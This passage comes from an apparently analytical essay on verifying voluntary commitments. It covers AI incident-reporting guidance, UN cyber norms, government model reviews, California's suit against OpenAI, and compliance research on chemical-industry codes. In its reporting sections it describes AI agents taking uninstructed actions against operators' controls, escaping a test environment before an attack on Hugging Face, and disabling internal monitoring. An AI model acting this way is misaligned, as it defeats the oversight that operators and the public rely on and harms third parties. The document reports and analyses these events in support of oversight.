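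A week later, on 16 October, the federal agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) published explicitly voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It uses the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI), and defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

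Three of the ten practices concern reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. Companies should meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily tell two of the agencies about control incidents and near-misses. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want companies to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

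The task force's head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, MeriTalk reports.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the "national security case" a developer makes before releasing a model. A report would therefore show which of the developer's assurances the incident had weakened.

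Since 1 October 2026, South Korea has required certain online service providers to report cybersecurity incidents within 24 hours, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A pending US rule would give companies in critical sectors 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident, starting when they reasonably believe it has occurred. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). It is meant mainly for organisations that suffer an incident, so it fits poorly when only the developer knows about it.

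A 24-hour deadline that runs from discovery would have cut Philadelphia's wait from 81 days to 73. To shorten it further, a rule would also have to require developers to search their records regularly, because a company could otherwise meet every deadline by not searching them.

### Why more reports can be good news

Suppose a company has 40 incidents in one year and detects and publishes four of them. The next year it improves both its models' behaviour and its monitoring, so it has 20 incidents and publishes the 16 it detects. Its published count has quadrupled even though it had half as many incidents.

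Anthropic's disclosures show how a wider search can produce more cases. The company first reviewed its cybersecurity tests, then a much broader set of transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet. In a passage that PJ Media quotes, it wrote that it had looked for cases as severe as those it reported in the summer, found none, and then searched for milder ones. The October cases are therefore weak evidence that its models' behaviour was getting worse. It is mildly reassuring that Anthropic found no other cases as severe as the summer ones, although outsiders have only the company's account of the search.

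The count also depends on the definition used. The TechRadar article estimates that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, and that the total is probably over 80 when other documented instances are included. The federal guidance excludes actions caused by an outsider's malicious instructions to a model, since it counts those as instructed. A company that applies the guidance strictly could report fewer cases than one that includes such actions, even if their models behaved identically.

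More reports can also mean that models are behaving worse, or that companies are running more of them. To tell these explanations apart, readers need to know how many runs a company searched, what it searched for and when each incident happened. Grouping incidents by the date they happened would prevent a review of old transcripts from looking like a sudden rise in misconduct.

An outside evaluator could estimate how many incidents a company had missed by independently searching the same transcripts. If the company finds 20 incidents, the evaluator finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the company has found two-thirds of the evaluator's incidents. If it found the same share of all incidents, there were about 30 in total, including five that neither search found. The estimate would be too low if both searches tended to miss the same kinds of incident, which is likely if they rely on similar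 software.

Public reactions to incidents affect how hard companies look for them. Philadelphia's police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and they had good reason to want faster notice. But a company that never reviewed its transcripts would have had nothing to report and escaped the criticism. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, assumes in its incident response guidance that incidents are inevitable. A monitor who accepts this would be more suspicious of a company that runs thousands of agents and reports no incidents than of one that reports several minor ones and explains how it found them.

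## How dependence on states affects verification

Governments can attribute cyberattacks, test AI models and demand documents that no researcher could get, but they often have a stake in the result. The same state can write a norm, be subject to it, report on its own conduct and judge the conduct of others. It can also hold secret evidence and decide which other monitors may take part. The more of these roles a state takes on, the harder it is to check its claims against evidence it doesn't control.

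| Role | UN cyber norms | AI companies' promises to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Author | States, by consensus | Governments and companies together |
| Subject | States | Companies |
| Reporter | Each state, about itself | Mostly each company, about itself |
| Judge | Other states, if anyone | Usually nobody, unless a law also applies |
| Holder of secret evidence | Intelligence agencies and armed forces | Companies, and agencies that test their models |
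| Gatekeeper | Any state can bar an outside group from formal UN sessions | Companies decide whom to let in, unless a law requires access |

### One government in several roles

Suppose a state's military secretly uses a cyberattack to shut down a neighbour's water supply. The state's diplomats helped write norm f, which covers critical infrastructure, and its foreign ministry reports to the UN on how well the state follows it. Its military holds the orders and logs from the attack. If a research institute traces the attack and then applies to attend the UN's cyber meetings, the state can block the application without giving a reason.

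States also had their own operations in mind when they wrote the norms. *UN Norms*, a 2026 commentary by James A. Lewis for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations, and that this limited the UN talks. Negotiators dealt with such operations only in general terms and routinely left out espionage. A monitor checking conduct against the eleven norms may therefore find little to object to if a state spies on its neighbours' defence ministries.

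Only Czechia has published its answers to the UN survey. When governments judge one another, they often do so as rivals. *Всемирный механизм в действии*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that EU members and several candidate countries accused Russia of aggressive cyber operations at the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026. The EU and the United Kingdom had imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations from Russia that month. Russia's delegate, Alexander Radovitsky, called the accusations false and fabricated and complained that the accusers had presented no evidence. The US delegate named Iran as a threat, and China's delegate criticised an unnamed country, evidently the United States.

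Radovitsky's complaint has some merit, since UN experts wrote in 2015 that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts. But Russia risked little by making it, because no UN body could order Russia to open its own records either. A neutral listener could not have determined who was right from what the delegates said.

The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding agreement to limit the spread of missile technology, relied on shared intelligence to verify compliance. Lewis reports very few breaches, which he credits to the members' common view of the danger. But the states with the best evidence about cyber operations are often each other's targets, so they have less reason to share it.

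A promise can also fail because each side interprets it for itself. In 2015 the United States and China promised each other not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. According to Lewis, the agreement collapsed after a few months, partly because the two governments disagreed about when national security justified such theft.

A neutral inspectorate would judge compliance instead of the states concerned. Lewis thinks a cyber equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would be technically difficult and "politically unacceptable". Nuclear inspectors can measure material at a declared plant, but a cyber operation can run from a rented server in a third country.

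### Fifty blocked applications

In 2020, a group of civil society organisations and researchers argued in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint civil society feedback on the Open-ended Working Group* that civil society should provide independent oversight and monitor how states carry out the norms, even though the norms are not binding. One signatory, Global Partners Digital, applied to take part in the Global Mechanism, but a state blocked its application in 2026.

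It was one of 50 organisations that states blocked that year, out of 92 non-governmental applicants, according to Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*. Russia objected to 43 of them, so other states alone blocked the remaining seven. A single objection is enough to block an applicant. The objecting state doesn't have to give a reason, and in almost every case it gave none. A blocked organisation has no formal appeal, and the body's chair can consult the objecting states for up to three months but cannot overrule them. Hakmeh and Kaspar disclose that their own organisations were among the 50, so they have an interest in the dispute.

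Kommersant reports that Russia and several other states want participating groups to be objective and unbiased, and that Russia blocked groups whose past assessments it considered politicised. European states also rejected some Russian applicants.

Requiring monitors to be impartial is reasonable, but under the current rules, the state that judges a group's impartiality may be one the group has criticised. Because states need not publish their reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a state blocked a security company over a biased report or an accurate one.

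Lewis gives a different reason for keeping the meetings small. He argues that countries with advanced cyber capabilities will not discuss them in front of outsiders, and that two major cyber powers will not engage seriously if companies and non-governmental groups take part. This is plausible for talks on new limits to military operations, but it is a weaker reason to exclude experts from discussions of how governments protect hospitals or handle reports of security flaws.

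Blocked groups can still send written contributions, hold events around the meetings and join discussions in the Mechanism's thematic groups. They can also publish their findings elsewhere, so the blocks do not prevent anyone from monitoring the norms. But the blocks keep many researchers out of the formal sessions, where they could raise a finding in front of the state concerned. Hakmeh and Kaspar add that poorer countries lose the most, because wealthy governments can consult their own companies and pay for their own research.

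### Promises to a White House that changed hands

The AI commitments cover the conduct of companies, not governments, so a government has less of its own conduct to hide. The risks are instead that the government loses interest, lacks the power to investigate, or has other business with the company.

President Biden's White House did not set up a monitor for the 2023 commitments. The commitments did not lapse when a new president took office in January 2025, but no federal office was responsible for checking whether companies kept them. If a company instead promises to report to the public every year, its audience stays the same after an election.

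The US federal institute that tests AI models has continued under a new president. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), major developers let it evaluate models before release under voluntary agreements, with a focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

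The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, also depends on companies' consent. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models. In April 2024, the press reported that several of them had not yet given the institute access to unreleased models.

These institutes have advantages over private evaluators. Their staff can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and the institutes do not need fees from the companies they test. But they can check particular claims about a model only as long as both the company and the government want them to. A company can withhold its next model, and a minister can cut an institute's budget or change its priorities. Neither institute can order a company to delay a release.

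### The secret review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up another voluntary check, a review of powerful models before their release. Under White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, the review has four parts:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
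2. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access.

The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence. The administration finalised the framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal who took part.

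In September Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". Even if that is accurate, outsiders don't know what standard the government applied, whether Astra met it, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers have seen the rules, but open-source developers largely have not. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the rules. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But on 30 October the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

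Some secrecy makes sense here, because developers could train their models to pass a published hacking test, and foreign governments could learn from it which attacks worry the NSA most. But publishing which models were reviewed, when, and whether each review finished before release would reveal little, and it would let the public check whether companies take part as they claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that people should not have to accept AI's outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

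It is also unclear how voluntary the review is. Hess (2026) raised this question in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, shortly before the administration finished the framework. A company that sells to the government or fears new regulation may find it hard to refuse. Such pressure could bring in more companies, but if officials apply it in private, outsiders cannot tell who resisted or what the government offered in return.

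### Customer, regulator and opponent

The US government also wants to use the models it reviews. The June order makes it policy to deploy the best AI technology rapidly. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A review that held up a model could therefore delay the government's own plans.

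A government can also come into conflict with a company it buys from. In early 2026 Anthropic, then a supplier to the Pentagon, refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that follows the White House Accord, combines several of these interests. Crowell & Moring list among its leaders Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Pentagon buys AI systems, and the FTC can take AI companies to court.

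This doesn't prove that the task force will treat any company unfairly. But readers should look for independent evidence before accepting its criticism of a company that has fought the Pentagon, or its praise for one whose models the armed forces need.

### When a broken promise breaks the law

States can also penalize companies that break voluntary promises. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, including claims that are likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that would matter to their decisions. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had broken privacy promises to its users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the resulting order.

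This approach suits some AI promises better than others. A false claim about how a company guards its model weights would be harder to challenge as consumer deception than a false promise to keep conversations private, because privacy may affect which chatbot people choose, while few choose one for its weight security. Vague wording also protects companies, since it is hard to prove that a company did not "work toward" something. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking an order or a specific rule.

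State attorneys general can enforce similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging among other things that the company had falsely assured users that its product was safe (Associated Press, 2026).

California's lawsuit of 16 November comes closer to testing a promise about how a company develops its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, yet in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. The state calls this a public nuisance and a breach of its unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It also wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits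 from those practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet tested the allegations.

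Before suing OpenAI, the state used its power to demand evidence by serving the company with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI provided little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A private evaluator who received so little could only complain or walk away, but the attorney general can ask a judge to compel OpenAI to provide more, and a trial could make some of that evidence public.

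Lawsuits like this may also discourage openness. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Other companies may decide it is safer to publish less or promise less.

A law that requires every large developer to publish a safety framework reduces this problem. California's Senate Bill 53 does this, and it also requires developers to follow their frameworks and prohibits materially false statements about how they do so. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Each company still writes much of the standard it must meet, but it faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

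In February 2026 a private watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments and California's new AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Anyone can make such an accusation from public documents, but only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties.

California has a large financial interest in the industry it polices. It attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attorney general had negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring in 2025 and secured concessions on safety, which he announced in *Attorney General Bonta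 Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025). California's lawsuit against OpenAI is some evidence that a state can depend on an industry and still act against it, though the outcome will be better evidence.

### The EU code and the audit laws

The European Union has tied a voluntary code to binding duties. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them, and requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties, which apply whether or not a company signs it. Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so each must show in some other way that it meets the duties covered by the parts it did not sign.

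The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. The American and British institutes have to negotiate for access to models.

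Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks, a report on each covered model, and prompt notice of serious incidents. The public gets much less, because companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders therefore rely on the Commission to reveal what it learns, much as they rely on the US government for the results of its secret review. Unlike the US government, the Commission can check a company's account without the company's agreement.

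Crowell & Moring report that in the United States, Illinois has made safety audits mandatory and California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. The White House Accord also calls for outside audits, but a company can leave the accord at any time. To escape a state's audit law, it would have to stop the activities the law covers. Such a law may still let the company choose a lenient auditor.

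State laws also depend on federal politics. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes evaluation by independent third parties. A federal law could extend audits nationwide, or replace stronger state rules with weaker ones.

### How far outsiders can replace states

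Non-state monitors have less money, less access and weaker legal protection than governments. Donors could help with the money. Britain gave the task force that became its AI institute an initial £100 million, more than most non-profit evaluators could hope to raise, but a narrow investigation by a few researchers costs far less.

Access is harder to fix, because companies control it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules to rely on and face a lopsided balance of power with the companies. A government institute that depends on companies' agreement has some of the same weakness, because only a regulator with legal powers can require access.

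Legal powers wouldn't improve the tests, though. The NSA would find it as hard as a charity does to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, described this difficulty to NPR.

Researchers who examine other people's systems can also get into legal trouble. The June order directs the US attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, and it contains no exception for research. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw it. Companies can also make legal demands. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project. A small watchdog has to find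 a lawyer to answer such a demand, and it has no subpoena power to investigate companies itself.

Even a private scheme run by the companies would need governments to tolerate it. The signatories of the White House Accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination on the pace of development.

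For AI commitments, private monitors and states can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An evaluator or watchdog can find a gap between what a company promised and what it did, and publish it even if officials would rather ignore it. A regulator can then demand the company's records. This works better when several governments can demand records, because a new US president cannot end an EU investigation.

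The UN cyber norms have no regulator above the states. Security companies and university researchers can publish their findings without anyone's permission, so for these norms they are the main alternative to accusations by rival governments. However, they rarely learn who ordered an operation.

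## Whether monitoring changes conduct

A monitor can describe a party's conduct accurately without influencing it. Measuring that influence is difficult because states and companies choose which promises to make and which schemes to join. A company that signs a safety pledge and then behaves well might have behaved just as well without the pledge or the monitoring. Scholars of international agreements have disagreed since the early 1990s about how much monitoring can achieve without penalties, and other researchers have tested parts of that dispute in studies of chemical plants, governments and Indian factories.

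### Two explanations for good compliance

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states rarely break treaties on purpose. They give three reasons to expect states to usually comply. Officials have limited time, so they tend to follow an existing rule without weighing its pros and cons again. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they feel a duty to obey what they have signed. That duty is probably weaker for voluntary norms, but the other two reasons still apply. For example, a company that has built a testing procedure to meet a commitment will probably keep using it if nothing else changes.

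By one account, many apparent violations come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. For example, a US-Soviet missile defence treaty required certain radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. It was debatable whether this counted as the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union later chose a site about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier US silence had encouraged it.

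If unclear rules and weak capacity cause most failures, the main remedies are clearer rules, practical help and more openness about what each party is doing. Chayes and Chayes do not claim to have proved that states generally comply, and they doubt that anyone could calculate a meaningful compliance rate. They ask, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

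Unclear text, too little time and limited capacity do not explain every failure to comply. The parties to the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, an air pollution agreement, never disagreed about what its text meant and had enough time to meet their obligations. Parties with greater political capacity did not comply better.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly keep their treaties, but think this may be because the treaties require little. They compare states to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time. If the orchestra switches to easier pieces, it may make as few mistakes as before, but this doesn't show that rehearsals are useless. States likewise choose what to promise, and they seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break.

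Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, had little depth. It reduced the number of launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%, which closely matched what both sides were already planning. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging gases credited to the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it.

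The promise that companies made to the White House in 2023 to report their models' capabilities was also shallow, because they do that anyway. Their perfect record on it is therefore no evidence that the promise changed anything.

Deeper promises need stronger penalties because they give each party more to gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs again for some number of periods. In their example, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a tariff cut of 5%. Even a threat to punish cheating forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

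Some historical cases fit this prediction. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was an ambitious arms control agreement, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan's battleship Yamato weighed 95% more than Japan had announced, a discrepancy that is hard to attribute to ambiguous wording. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it easier to retaliate against a country that broke the rules.

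Other cases fit the theory less well. Late in the Cold War and just after it, states agreed to large cuts in missiles and conventional forces with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts may have been less demanding than they look, because the Soviet political system was changing or had already collapsed. That may be true, but it makes their theory hard to test, because a supporter can always argue that any promise a state kept without the threat of punishment must have been easy to keep.

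Each theory explains some failures better than others. A small state with no emergency response team needs training and money before it can answer a request for help under norm h. Weak capacity is a poor explanation when a wealthy AI company fails to publish a document it promised, or when an intelligence agency breaks into a foreign response team's network.

### Why parties choose promises that do not bind

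Downs and colleagues' argument applies even more strongly to voluntary promises, because parties choose how binding a promise is as well as what it covers. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes three ways to make an agreement softer: less precise wording, weaker obligations, and less power for outside bodies to interpret or apply the rules. The UN cyber norms are soft in all three ways.

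Governments and companies can have good reasons to prefer soft agreements. According to Abbott and Snidal, these are easier to reach, help parties deal with uncertainty, intrude less on sovereignty and make compromise easier. Penalties between states can also hurt the side that imposes them, so states may prefer an agreement without penalties if they expect occasional breaches that punishment would not prevent.

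A party may choose a voluntary commitment because it needs flexibility or because it doesn't intend to change much. The list of signatories doesn't show which motive each party had. Good compliance figures don't show this either, unless the observer knows what each party would have done without the commitment.

### A model of the decision

A simple model can show when monitoring should change conduct. Let *c* be what a party gives up by complying, and *L* what it loses, such as customers, contracts or the trust of other governments, if others conclude that it broke its promise. Let *p* be the chance that others expose the party if it breaks the promise, and *q* the chance that they wrongly blame it if it keeps the promise.

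A party that keeps its promise pays *c* and also faces an expected loss of *q* × *L* from false blame. A party that breaks it saves *c* but faces an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Keeping the promise is therefore cheaper when:

*c* < *L* × (*p* − *q*)

Suppose compliance costs 10, the loss from exposure is 50, and monitors catch 30% of breaches without ever blaming an innocent party. Breaking the promise then adds 50 × 0.30, or 15, to the party's expected loss from exposure. This is more than compliance costs, so the party complies. If the monitors still catch 30% of breaches but also blame 15% of innocent parties, complying protects the party less. Breaking the promise now adds only 50 × (0.30 − 0.15), or 7.5, to its expected loss, so the party breaks it.

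False blame is a risk for both states and companies. Victims can blame the wrong state for a cyberattack, and scorers can give a zero to a company that is careful but secretive.

The next table starts from the case with false blame and changes one or two numbers at a time.

| Change | Cost | Loss | Chance of exposure | Chance of false blame | Loss × difference in chances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
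| None | 10 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 7.5 | Breaks the promise |
| Clearer rules make false blame rarer | 10 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 12.5 | Complies |
| Training and money lower the cost | 6 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 7.5 | Complies |
| Monitors detect more breaches | 10 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 12.5 | Complies |
| Customers or governments react more strongly | 10 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 10.5 | Complies |
| Clearer rules, but a more demanding promise | 20 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 12.5 | Breaks the promise |

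In this model, Chayes and Chayes' remedies work by making compliance easier or false blame less likely. As Downs and colleagues would expect, the remedies stop working once the promise is demanding enough, unless exposure also becomes more likely or more damaging.

The model leaves out some possibilities. A government without trained staff may be unable to comply even if it wants to. A company can reduce its chance of exposure by not searching its records for incidents. If nobody outside cares about a promise, the party loses nothing from exposure, and even perfect monitoring gives it no reason to keep the promise.

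Some parties also gain, on balance, from doing what the promise asks. Suppose half the companies in an industry already test their products because customers demand it, and only those companies sign a pledge to test. A monitor would find that every signatory complied, even though neither the pledge nor the monitor had any effect. Researchers call this self-selection, and studies of voluntary schemes differ mainly in how they try to account for it.

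### What happened when chemical companies joined a code

The most thorough evidence on a voluntary industry code comes from Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably. The association required all members to adopt the code, which contained over 100 management practices. Each year, every company assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The companies did not have to get these assessments verified by an outside party, and the association had not expelled any company for failing to meet the code.

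King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied whether members of the scheme reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They tracked 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register in which factories must report toxic emissions. About 130 of the firms belonged to the scheme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

The study weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then estimated how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level. A firm counted as improving if its facilities' emissions fell relative to those of similar facilities.

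The firms that joined already tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than those that did not. They also polluted more than other firms in the same branches of the industry, and they operated in dirtier branches. King and Lenox suggest that these firms had more to gain from the scheme's protection and advice.

King and Lenox used two methods to separate the effect of membership from these differences. One compares members with non-members, adjusting for size, visibility, past emissions and other measured characteristics. The other compares each firm or facility with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms or facilities, measured or not. A negative number in the table means that members improved more slowly.

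| Unit | Comparison | Estimated effect of membership | Standard error | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | With non-members | −0.045 | 0.014 | Yes |
| Firms | With themselves over time | −0.070 | 0.040 | No |
| Facilities | With non-members | −0.021 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Facilities | With themselves over time | −0.009 | 0.021 | No |

The slowdown of 0.045 for firms is small, about a ninth of the typical spread in yearly improvement. When each firm is compared with itself over time, the data are compatible with anything from a larger slowdown to almost no effect. This comparison uses only the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the code did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

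The industry-wide results suggest one way that harm could arise. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and other outsiders may have turned their attention to non-members. If so, joining gave members some relief from scrutiny. But members may also have reported their emissions more fully at first, which would make their starting point look worse than it was.

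### A second look at the same code

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tested Responsible Care again on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. They thought the earlier study relied on poor data about changes in factories' output. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of its new output to its old as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also pointed out that self-selection could make the scheme look better than it is, if the firms that join would have cut pollution anyway, or worse, if firms join because they are struggling and want advice.

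The raw figures make the scheme look more effective than it was. Between 1990 and 2000, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year at other plants. But members started with more pollution, and new federal rules were forcing plants with large hazardous emissions to reduce them whether or not they belonged to the scheme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed something that would make a firm more likely to join Responsible Care without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying, so they used the circumstances of the firm's other plants. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join. Membership would cover all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana that the New Jersey pressure did not directly affect. If Dow joined because of that pressure and the scheme worked, pollution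 at the Louisiana plant should fall.

The researchers found that membership did not reduce pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7–9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme, enough to cancel about a year of the general decline. A small group of plants improved because of the scheme, but a much larger group got worse. After adjusting for measured differences, the researchers concluded that firms joined mainly because they found it harder to reduce pollution. Simple comparisons with non-members had therefore probably made the scheme look somewhat worse than it was, but correcting for this still did not show that it reduced pollution on average.

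The method assumes that pressure on a company's New Jersey plant does not directly affect its Louisiana plant. This assumption fails if the company learns from cleaning up the first plant how to clean up the second more cheaply. The researchers ran statistical checks on the assumption, but such checks cannot completely rule out the problem.

Both studies describe Responsible Care before it introduced outside certification in 2002, so neither can show whether certification helped. They are most relevant to unmonitored promises such as the White House commitments of 2023.

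### Promises under a regulator's eye

A voluntary promise may work better when a regulator is watching the company for other reasons. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to regulate themselves, and the study examined when these commitments led to better compliance.

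Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. A facility that promises to improve while inspectors are threatening it may mainly want to end the threat. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments.

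This design compares the conditions under which organisations make promises, so it doesn't assume that all volunteers are alike. But regulators don't choose at random which facilities to watch or threaten. They probably threaten those they expect to misbehave, which could explain part of the poor result for promises made under threat. If regulators also mostly watch likely offenders, closely watched facilities should have done worse, but they did better, which makes the finding on surveillance more convincing.

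Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* studied facilities that committed to police themselves, which usually means finding their own violations and reporting them to the regulator. It found that these facilities went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinised them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but the study found no evidence of either among those with worse records.

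These results create a dilemma for regulators. Fewer inspections are a natural reward for a company that reports its own problems, but close surveillance is one of the conditions under which companies keep such promises. A regulator could reduce this problem by reserving the reward for companies with good records. AI regulators would struggle to do this at first, because most AI companies have only a short record, much of it self-reported.

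### Reports, ratings and lists for governments

Governments are harder to study than factories because there are fewer of them and no neutral instrument records most of what they do. Researchers have still found signs that monitoring can influence governments' conduct.

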